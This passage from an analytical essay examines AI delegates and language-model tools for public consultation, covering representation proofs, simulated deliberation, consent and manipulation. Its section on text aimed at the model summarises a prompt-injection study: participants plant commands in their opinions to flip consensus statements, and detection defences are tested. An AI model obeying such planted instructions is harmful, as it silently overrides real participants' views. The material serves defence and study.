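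For each person in the population, the proof considers up to *k* groups of different sizes, each made up of the people whose views are closest to theirs. The required sample grows slowly because the chance of badly under-representing any one group falls exponentially with sample size, while the number of groups rises only in proportion to the population. With ε = 0.03, each tenfold increase in population requires only about 1,300 more simulations. A standing pool has to work for many questions, and by the same reasoning about 24,000 simulations are enough for a million questions fixed in advance.

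The guarantee is weaker for the population than for the pool. A group needs 13% of the population, instead of 10%, to be sure of one place in ten. The answer it gets may be up to four times as far from its members' views as the best omitted answer. If everyone in the group is within 10 degrees of the omitted answer, the guaranteed rating falls from 0.98 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect fit. At 20 degrees it falls from 0.94 to 0.17, and from 45 degrees there is no guarantee. Smaller pools raise the threshold. With a pool of 1,000, which Kraiczy and colleagues mention as an example, and a population the size of the United States, a group would need about 21% to be sure of a place.

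The theorem also assumes that everyone judges answers in the same space, so that a person's rating depends only on the angle between their view and the answer. It does not cover people who judge answers by a feature missing from that space. It further assumes that each simulated person gives the answer their real counterpart would like best. Finally, it assumes that the real people behind the pool are a random sample, but volunteers who agree to have a delegate are probably not a random sample.

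Kraiczy and colleagues tested the router on simulations of the 310 Remesh participants and of users of a Reddit forum who judge strangers' personal conflicts. For every number of places from three to ten, it met the standard more often than k-means or a random choice. But the tests measured how well the chosen answers represented the simulated pool and treated each simulated answer as the real person's view, so they cannot show whether the real people would have agreed with their simulations.

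One test question was whether pension fund managers may consider ethics when investing, and about 80% of the simulated people said yes. With four places, a group needs 25% of the pool to claim one, so the 20% who disagreed had no claim. K-means failed the standard because it gave dissenters places at the majority's expense. Leaving the dissenters out is fair as proportional representation, but a user who wants to see the range of opinion might never learn that a fifth of the pool disagreed. A reply could avoid this by reporting both the selected answers and how opinion in the pool divides.

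### Simulated deliberation

Delegates could also discuss a question before they answer it. This is appealing because real deliberations are too expensive to hold for every new question. Jang and colleagues used six language models, including two from the GPT-6 series, to test whether simulated deliberations resemble real ones.

In each simulated room, six personas, three on each side of a policy question, read the discussion and spoke once per round for three rounds. Depending on the model, 35 to 50% changed sides. They replied to one another and almost doubled the number of different reasons they gave. Jang and colleagues then ran the same personas again without showing them what the others said. In five of the six models, the results were nearly the same. The other speakers' influence amounted to about a third of a persona per room. Other language models rated the monologues at least as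 highly as the debates for reasoning and respect, so a thoughtful transcript is poor evidence that anyone was persuaded.

They also compared the method with a real event, a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens that considered whether construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, should resume. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real first-wave survey records. Before any discussion, the agents' support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% across the six models. After three rounds of debate it ranged from 31% to 49%, so every model produced a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real decision. All six models contained knowledge of what the real panel had recommended, and giving the plant a fictional name barely changed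 the results.

A defender can reply that this test was limited and that better delegates might do better. Each agent had only its person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and read short summaries, while the real panel heard experts and asked them questions. When Jang and colleagues gave agents their person's real starting answer, the results came closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents kept the side they had been given. In that case the simulation adds little to the original survey.

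Even if the simulations were accurate, taking part would still have value beyond the result, because people learn why others disagree and can hold each other to what they said. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues for keeping language models out of formal decisions and using them to strengthen informal public debate. Supporters of delegates can answer that the alternative is often no public involvement, since a developer's staff will settle most new questions by themselves. That is a good reason to let delegates advise the staff or flag questions for a real vote, but it does not justify counting a delegate's answer as the person's own vote.

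Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments. A real panel could read the arguments and reject any that seem foolish, so mistakes would do less harm than in a simulated vote. The researchers had no data on the arguments real people would make, so they could not test whether the models miss important ones.

### Opinion change, new subjects, consent and withdrawal

Even a good delegate becomes less accurate as the person it represents changes their mind. Suppose delegates were right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a fifth of people have since changed sides. If those changes are unrelated to the delegates' errors, accuracy falls to 65%. A shift of that size is plausible, since opinions in Meta's 2023 forum moved by about that much on some questions.

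The organiser can detect this by putting each new question to the delegates and to at least 100 randomly chosen people. Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether the delegates now lean one way, and the organiser can use the people's answers to correct the total. If the corrected result is still close, everybody should get the question. People whose delegates are often wrong should also answer some new questions so that the organiser can update their records.

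Votes on a new subject are harder to predict, because a person's record may contain nothing relevant. Gudiño-Rosero gives the pandemic as an example of an event for which past records may be a poor guide. For AI, the equivalent might be a system suddenly gaining the ability to spend a user's money. Organisers should test delegates by hiding whole subjects from them, since prediction looks much easier when tests hide only scattered answers, as in Kim and Lee's survey study. By default, delegates should abstain on a subject their person has never addressed.

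Someone may let an organiser keep their answers without agreeing to be simulated, or agree to be simulated without letting the simulation vote. A person who comments on a public forum has agreed to none of this. General enthusiasm for AI is not consent either. In a 2019 survey of eight European countries, 25% of respondents favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. But an "AI mayor" candidate in Tama, near Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and only 516 in 2022.

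A person who lets a delegate vote for them should be able to see each vote and reverse it before the result is final. If there are hundreds of votes a year, hardly anyone will check them all, so the organiser cannot treat silence as approval. It seems better to ask people to confirm a few votes where the delegate was unsure or the result was close, and to publish how many votes people confirmed, changed or never looked at.

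Withdrawal is easiest when the delegate is a stored record that the software puts into a prompt, because deleting the record ends the delegate. It is harder when the organiser has tuned one model on everybody's answers, as in the Brazilian study, because removing one person's influence with certainty means retraining the model without their data. Before collecting any answers, organisers should decide how withdrawal will work and whether it affects earlier votes. They should also give each delegate an expiry date, perhaps a year after the person last confirmed it, so that it does not keep voting for someone who has died or lost interest.

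## Manipulation by participants, operators and developers

Prediction errors and outdated delegates can distort a consultation unintentionally, but some people also have reasons to distort it deliberately when the result may become a developer's rules. Participants can misstate their views, enrol more than once or write text meant to manipulate the model. The operator who runs the process can choose settings that favour one result. The developer whose conduct is under discussion may also supply the model that interprets the answers.

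### Misstating one's own view

Suppose four participants need a slate of two statements, and these are their true ratings:

| Statement | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Second-highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| W | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A bloc has two members, so Process 1 compares second-highest ratings. If everyone rates honestly, Y wins the first place on the slate and participants 3 and 4 leave. X then beats W by 4 to 3, so the slate is Y and X.

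If participant 1 claims to rate X at only 2, Y still wins the first place, but W beats X 3 to 2 for the second. Participant 1 then gets a statement they rate 6 instead of 4, and participant 2 gets one they rate 3 instead of 4.

The slate of Y and W satisfies BJR even under the true ratings, because participant 2, who would rather have X, needs a second person to form a bloc, and participant 1 prefers W. Both slates satisfy BJR, so a check for valid complaints cannot reveal the lie. The average rating of people's own statements even rises from 4.5 to 4.75, which makes the manipulated slate look better.

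Lying can also backfire. Suppose participant 2 rates W at only 1, and there is another statement, Z, that participant 1 rates 3 and participant 2 rates 5. If everyone answers honestly, X still gets the second place. If participant 1 claims to rate X at 2, Z gets that place instead, and participant 1 ends up with a statement they rate 3 rather than one they rate 4.

Such precise lies are difficult in generative social choice, because the statements have not been written when participants answer. Participants also do not rate X directly, so participant 1 would have to write something that leads the model to predict a low rating. But exaggeration may work without knowing the candidate statements. Because the model leaves out whatever members of a cluster fundamentally disagree on, someone who presents every preference as a matter of principle may influence the draft more than someone who admits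 they could accept either option. Polis gives strategic participants more information, because it shows them a live map of the opinion groups while voting is still open.

### Why proportional rules invite it

A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misstating their preferences. Electing the candidates with the most approvals is strategyproof, but it lets a majority win every seat. Under proportional rules, voters can free ride by hiding their support for a candidate who will win anyway.

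Peters (2021) gives an example with five voters and three places in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*. Three voters approve *a*, *b* and *c*, and two approve *a*, *b* and *d*. The scoring rule that Halpern and colleagues use, in which each additional winner a voter approves adds less to the score, elects *a*, *b* and *c*. If one of the two voters who approve *d* claims to approve only *d*, the rule elects *a*, *b* and *d*, and that voter gets all three candidates they actually approve.

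Peters proves that no rule for yes-or-no ballots can avoid this problem when *n* voters fill *k* places, *k* is at least three, and *n* is a multiple of *k*. Specifically, no such rule can meet three weak conditions at once. First, if *n/k* voters approve one candidate and nothing else, and nobody else approves that candidate, the candidate must win, at least when the electorate divides neatly into separate parties. Second, no voter may gain an extra approved winner by leaving a candidate off their ballot. Third, the rule may not elect candidates whom nobody approves.

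The proof starts with three voters, three places and four candidates. The first voter approves *a* and *b*, the second approves *c*, and the third approves *d*. Each voter is a third of the electorate, so *c* and *d* must win. Suppose the rule gives the last place to *a*.

The second voter now approves *a* as well as *c*. The winners must still be *a*, *c* and *d*, because otherwise this voter could leave *a* off the ballot and get both favourites. Next, the first voter switches to approving only *b*. Then *b* and *d* must win, and the last place must go to *c*. If it went to *a*, the first voter could have dropped *a* from the previous ballot and had both *a* and *b* elected. Peters repeats these moves with different voters until one of them could gain by returning to the original ballots, which contradicts strategyproofness.

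Any rule that guarantees BJR meets the first requirement, so the conflict also applies to it, at least for slates of distinct, supported statements. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* for elections in which one option can take several places, provided the rule treats all voters alike. Peters has a separate theorem for two places, which assumes an even number of voters, at least four candidates and protection against any false ballot. The example with X, W and Y illustrates the same tension, but these theorems don't cover it because it uses graded ratings.

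Delemazure and colleagues also describe a weaker but achievable protection, which requires only that people who approve nothing on the slate cannot gain by lying. The Chamberlin–Courant rule, which picks the slate that gives the most people at least one approved statement, has this property. An honest ballot from someone the chosen slate leaves out already counts for every slate containing a statement they approve, and not for the chosen one, so a false ballot cannot help them.

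This would not stop participant 1, who already has a statement they like and wants a better one. An organiser could remove that incentive by asking only whether a statement is acceptable, but would then learn less about how well each statement fits. The Chamberlin–Courant rule also drops the equal shares that BJR requires.

### Enrolling many times

False accounts are a cruder way to gain influence. Suppose 100 genuine participants need a slate of five statements. Someone who adds 25 accounts with the same opinion controls a fifth of the 125 participants, enough to claim a place on the slate. A group of 12 genuine participants needs only ten false accounts, since 22 is a fifth of 110. With *n* genuine participants and *k* places, someone with no genuine supporters needs *n*/(*k* − 1) false accounts to claim a place, so longer slates require fewer. With ten places, 12 accounts are enough.

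Participants in Fish and colleagues' abortion survey took a median of 26 minutes, so one person would need about 11 hours to fill in 25 surveys by hand. A language model could write the answers in minutes. Careful fraud might also get past the survey's screening for answers written by language models.

False accounts can also block statements in a system that uses group-aware consensus, as Collective Constitutional AI did. If enough false accounts vote alike, the software treats them as another opinion group. If only 10% of that group agrees with a statement, the software multiplies the statement's score by 0.1.

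### Text aimed at the model

Participants' answers go into the model's prompt, so a participant can write instructions to the model instead of an opinion, which security researchers call prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero measured its effect using opinions from the UK deliberations behind the Habermas Machine. Each prompt contained a policy question and three to six opinions, and he replaced one opinion with planted text. Seven language models wrote consensus statements with and without the planted text. He kept only the cases in which the statement written without it matched the majority's view, which left 35,521 comparisons.

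Groups without a clear majority were the most exposed to manipulation. Text planted in favour of a policy turned 79% of ambiguous statements into agreement, compared with 58% of statements that had opposed the policy. Text planted against a policy turned 49% of ambiguous statements and 35% of supportive ones into opposition. Direct commands and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. For nearly all the models, planted text worked better when it favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

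Part of this effect would occur without any instruction, because the planted text replaced a genuine opinion and an evenly split group can change sides when one member does. All seven models were also fairly small, so the strongest current models may resist better. However, an instruction that the model obeys may keep its influence as a group grows, unlike an ordinary opinion.

In tests of defences on one small model, a detector caught 99.3% of the planted texts and flagged no genuine opinions. Replacing the flagged texts with a note that an opinion had been deleted reduced the share of statements whose position had shifted only from 57.9% to 47.7%. Most of the remaining failures therefore cannot have come from the planted text. The model still had to work out what most other participants thought, and it was bad at counting.

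Reducing each opinion to a position and a few reasons lowered the figure to 41.6%. Training the model to tally the positions before writing lowered it to 20.2%, but the full defence also changed the position of about 15% of statements when nobody had planted anything. Gudiño-Rosero notes that attackers can study any published detector and design text that evades it.

Generative social choice has some protection against manipulation because ordinary software does the counting. The model also predicts each person's ratings from a prompt containing only that person's answers, so text planted in one person's answers cannot directly change the predictions for others. Planted text can still influence a statement that the model writes for a whole cluster, and if the statement repeats a planted instruction, that instruction will reach every prediction of how people would rate the statement. Fish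 and colleagues say their process needs hardening against malicious input before anyone uses it for important decisions.

Another approach is to remove the incentive to manipulate. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) studies search tools that summarise web pages, some of which contain instructions telling the tool to promote their message. It proposes filtering sources before summarising them, so that truthful reporting becomes a source's best strategy. This is harder to apply to a consultation, because other sources can contradict a false claim about opening hours but cannot reveal an insincere opinion.

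### What an operator can choose

The operator decides whom to recruit, what background information to give them, which example statements they rate, which model and prompts to use, how many statements the slate contains and which run to publish. Small and colleagues warn that even routine work on Polis, such as writing the first statements and moderating the rest, risks "silencing voices or biasing results". An operator can have good reasons for each choice and still get the result they wanted.

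BJR protects only the people who take part, so the choice of sample can affect which views are represented. If 18% of the public hold a view, about one in three random samples of 100 people will include at least 20 supporters, the number needed for a place on a slate of five. An operator who wants the view included could draw three samples and keep the one with the most supporters. The chance that at least one of the three has enough is about 70%.

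An operator could also rerun the process until it produces a slate they like, because the model's drafts and some of the clusters vary at random. If a statement appears on the slate in 20% of runs, an operator who runs the process ten times has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) shows how much settings can matter when a model simulates survey respondents. Cummins simulated 85 people who had answered two psychological questionnaires, using 252 combinations of model, model settings, demographic detail and ways of presenting the questions. The combinations differed substantially in how well they ranked people, reproduced the spread of answers and estimated the link between the two questionnaires. A combination that did well on one measure often did poorly on another, so there was no single best combination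 that an operator could be expected to use.

Cummins then repeated part of a published study with 66 alternative combinations. The correlation between the patterns in the simulated and human answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. An author could have reported a failure or a success, depending on the combination.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied models that label texts, for example by political position. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 studies with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Where human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect 94.4% of the time. Real effects could be hidden in 98.1% of cases and reversed in 68.3%. They add that nobody can reliably tell afterwards whether a researcher chose the model and prompt honestly.

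With a randomly chosen reasonable setting, honest researchers also reached a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses using the best models and about half using small models. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in this risk. These percentages don't apply to slates, because they come from statistical tests, where a small change can move a result across a threshold. But Process 1 also has thresholds, because a statement either wins or loses its round.

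The choice of model alone can change what people appear to think, as it did when Jang and colleagues simulated the Korean panel on nuclear power.

An operator who wants to play down a minority may be able to do so with an ordinary model-written summary. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people each gave their opinion on one of ten questions and then judged a model-written summary of public opinion on it. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. An operator who notices this and publishes the summary anyway is choosing to under-represent the minority.

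### When the developer supplies the model

Developers have a direct interest in consultations about their own products, and they often also supply the model. The pilot on chatbot personalisation asked about a subject on which OpenAI had sought public input. OpenAI partly funded the work, and its GPT-4 predicted the ratings and wrote the slate. Small and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, tested Anthropic's Claude as a tool for Polis.

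Neither case shows that the developer's interest affected the results. A company that wants more user data might not welcome the personalisation slate's emphasis on privacy and user control.

The conflict of interest is greater in OpenAI's 2025 study of its specification. OpenAI chose the prompts, generated the replies and announced that people "largely agree" with the specification. It also used its own model to interpret the document, though a different model can give different results. A developer trains its models to follow its rules, so such a model may treat those rules as more reasonable than the public does. It may also soften criticism of the company when it summarises answers.

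An organiser can test whether a model's predictions favour its developer. Participants could rate some statements that criticise the developer and some that support it, while models from several suppliers predict the ratings. If only the developer's own model underestimates support for the critical statements, the organiser should use a different model. With 100 participants, a bias of half a point on a scale from 0 to 6 should be detectable.

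### Safeguards and their limits

| Safeguard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Repeated enrolment | Exaggeration, and real people paid to give an answer |
| Separating participants' text from instructions | Much planted text | Text that evades the filter |
| Models from different suppliers | One model's bias, including towards its developer | Errors the models share |
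| Settings fixed in advance | Changing prompts, *k* or the published run after seeing results | Poor or slanted settings chosen at the start |
| Published inputs | Hidden deletions, duplicates and misleading summaries | People the operator never invited |
| Outside reruns | Selective publication and mistakes in the software | False answers in the data |
| Final human vote | Bad predictions and statements, whatever caused them | False accounts and strategic votes |

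Identity checks need not link names to opinions. A separate body can confirm that each person is eligible and give them a single-use code, so the operator sees codes instead of names. Some people may still decline to take part for fear of exposure, especially on a subject like abortion.

Separating participants' text from instructions works best when the model does no counting and sees as few participants as possible in each prompt. A person should review flagged answers before removing them, because wrongly deleting one silences a real participant. Reducing answers to positions and reasons limits the influence of planted text, but it loses nuance, and the model doing this can introduce errors.

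An organiser can easily combine predictions from different suppliers' models so that no single supplier decides the result. If three models predict a participant's rating of a statement as 2, 5 and 5, for example, the organiser can use the middle value, 5. This offers less protection against planted text, since all seven models in Gudiño-Rosero's tests were vulnerable to it.

The operator should publish the prompts, model versions, number of places and rules for removing answers before recruiting anyone. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering settings in advance and reporting every combination tried. An operator could still privately try many random seeds, the numbers that determine the software's random choices, and register the most convenient one. To prevent this, the operator can commit to taking the seed from a public lottery draw held after the survey closes.

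Fish and colleagues published their participants' full responses, and Boehmer and colleagues published the code for PROSE. Outsiders need both the responses and the code to repeat a process. They also need the model, which its supplier may withdraw or change, so an organiser should use an openly available model or save every reply. Participants' answers should stay private until the survey closes, since others could use them to plan strategic answers. A rerun will rarely reproduce a slate word for word, so it is more useful to run the process 20 times and report how often each position wins a place.

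A final human vote protects against the most kinds of manipulation, because it works regardless of how a bad statement reached the slate. It can also supply the human judgments that Baumann and colleagues found valuable. In their tests, using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors.

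But the vote can itself be manipulated. With 100 participants and five places on the slate, 20 people who are already well represented could rate every statement on it at 0 and one of their own at 6. The slate would then fail the "trust, but verify" test, and they might get one they prefer. An organiser can make this harder by having a fresh random sample vote as well, and by investigating any complaint that comes from the original participants but has almost no support in the fresh sample.
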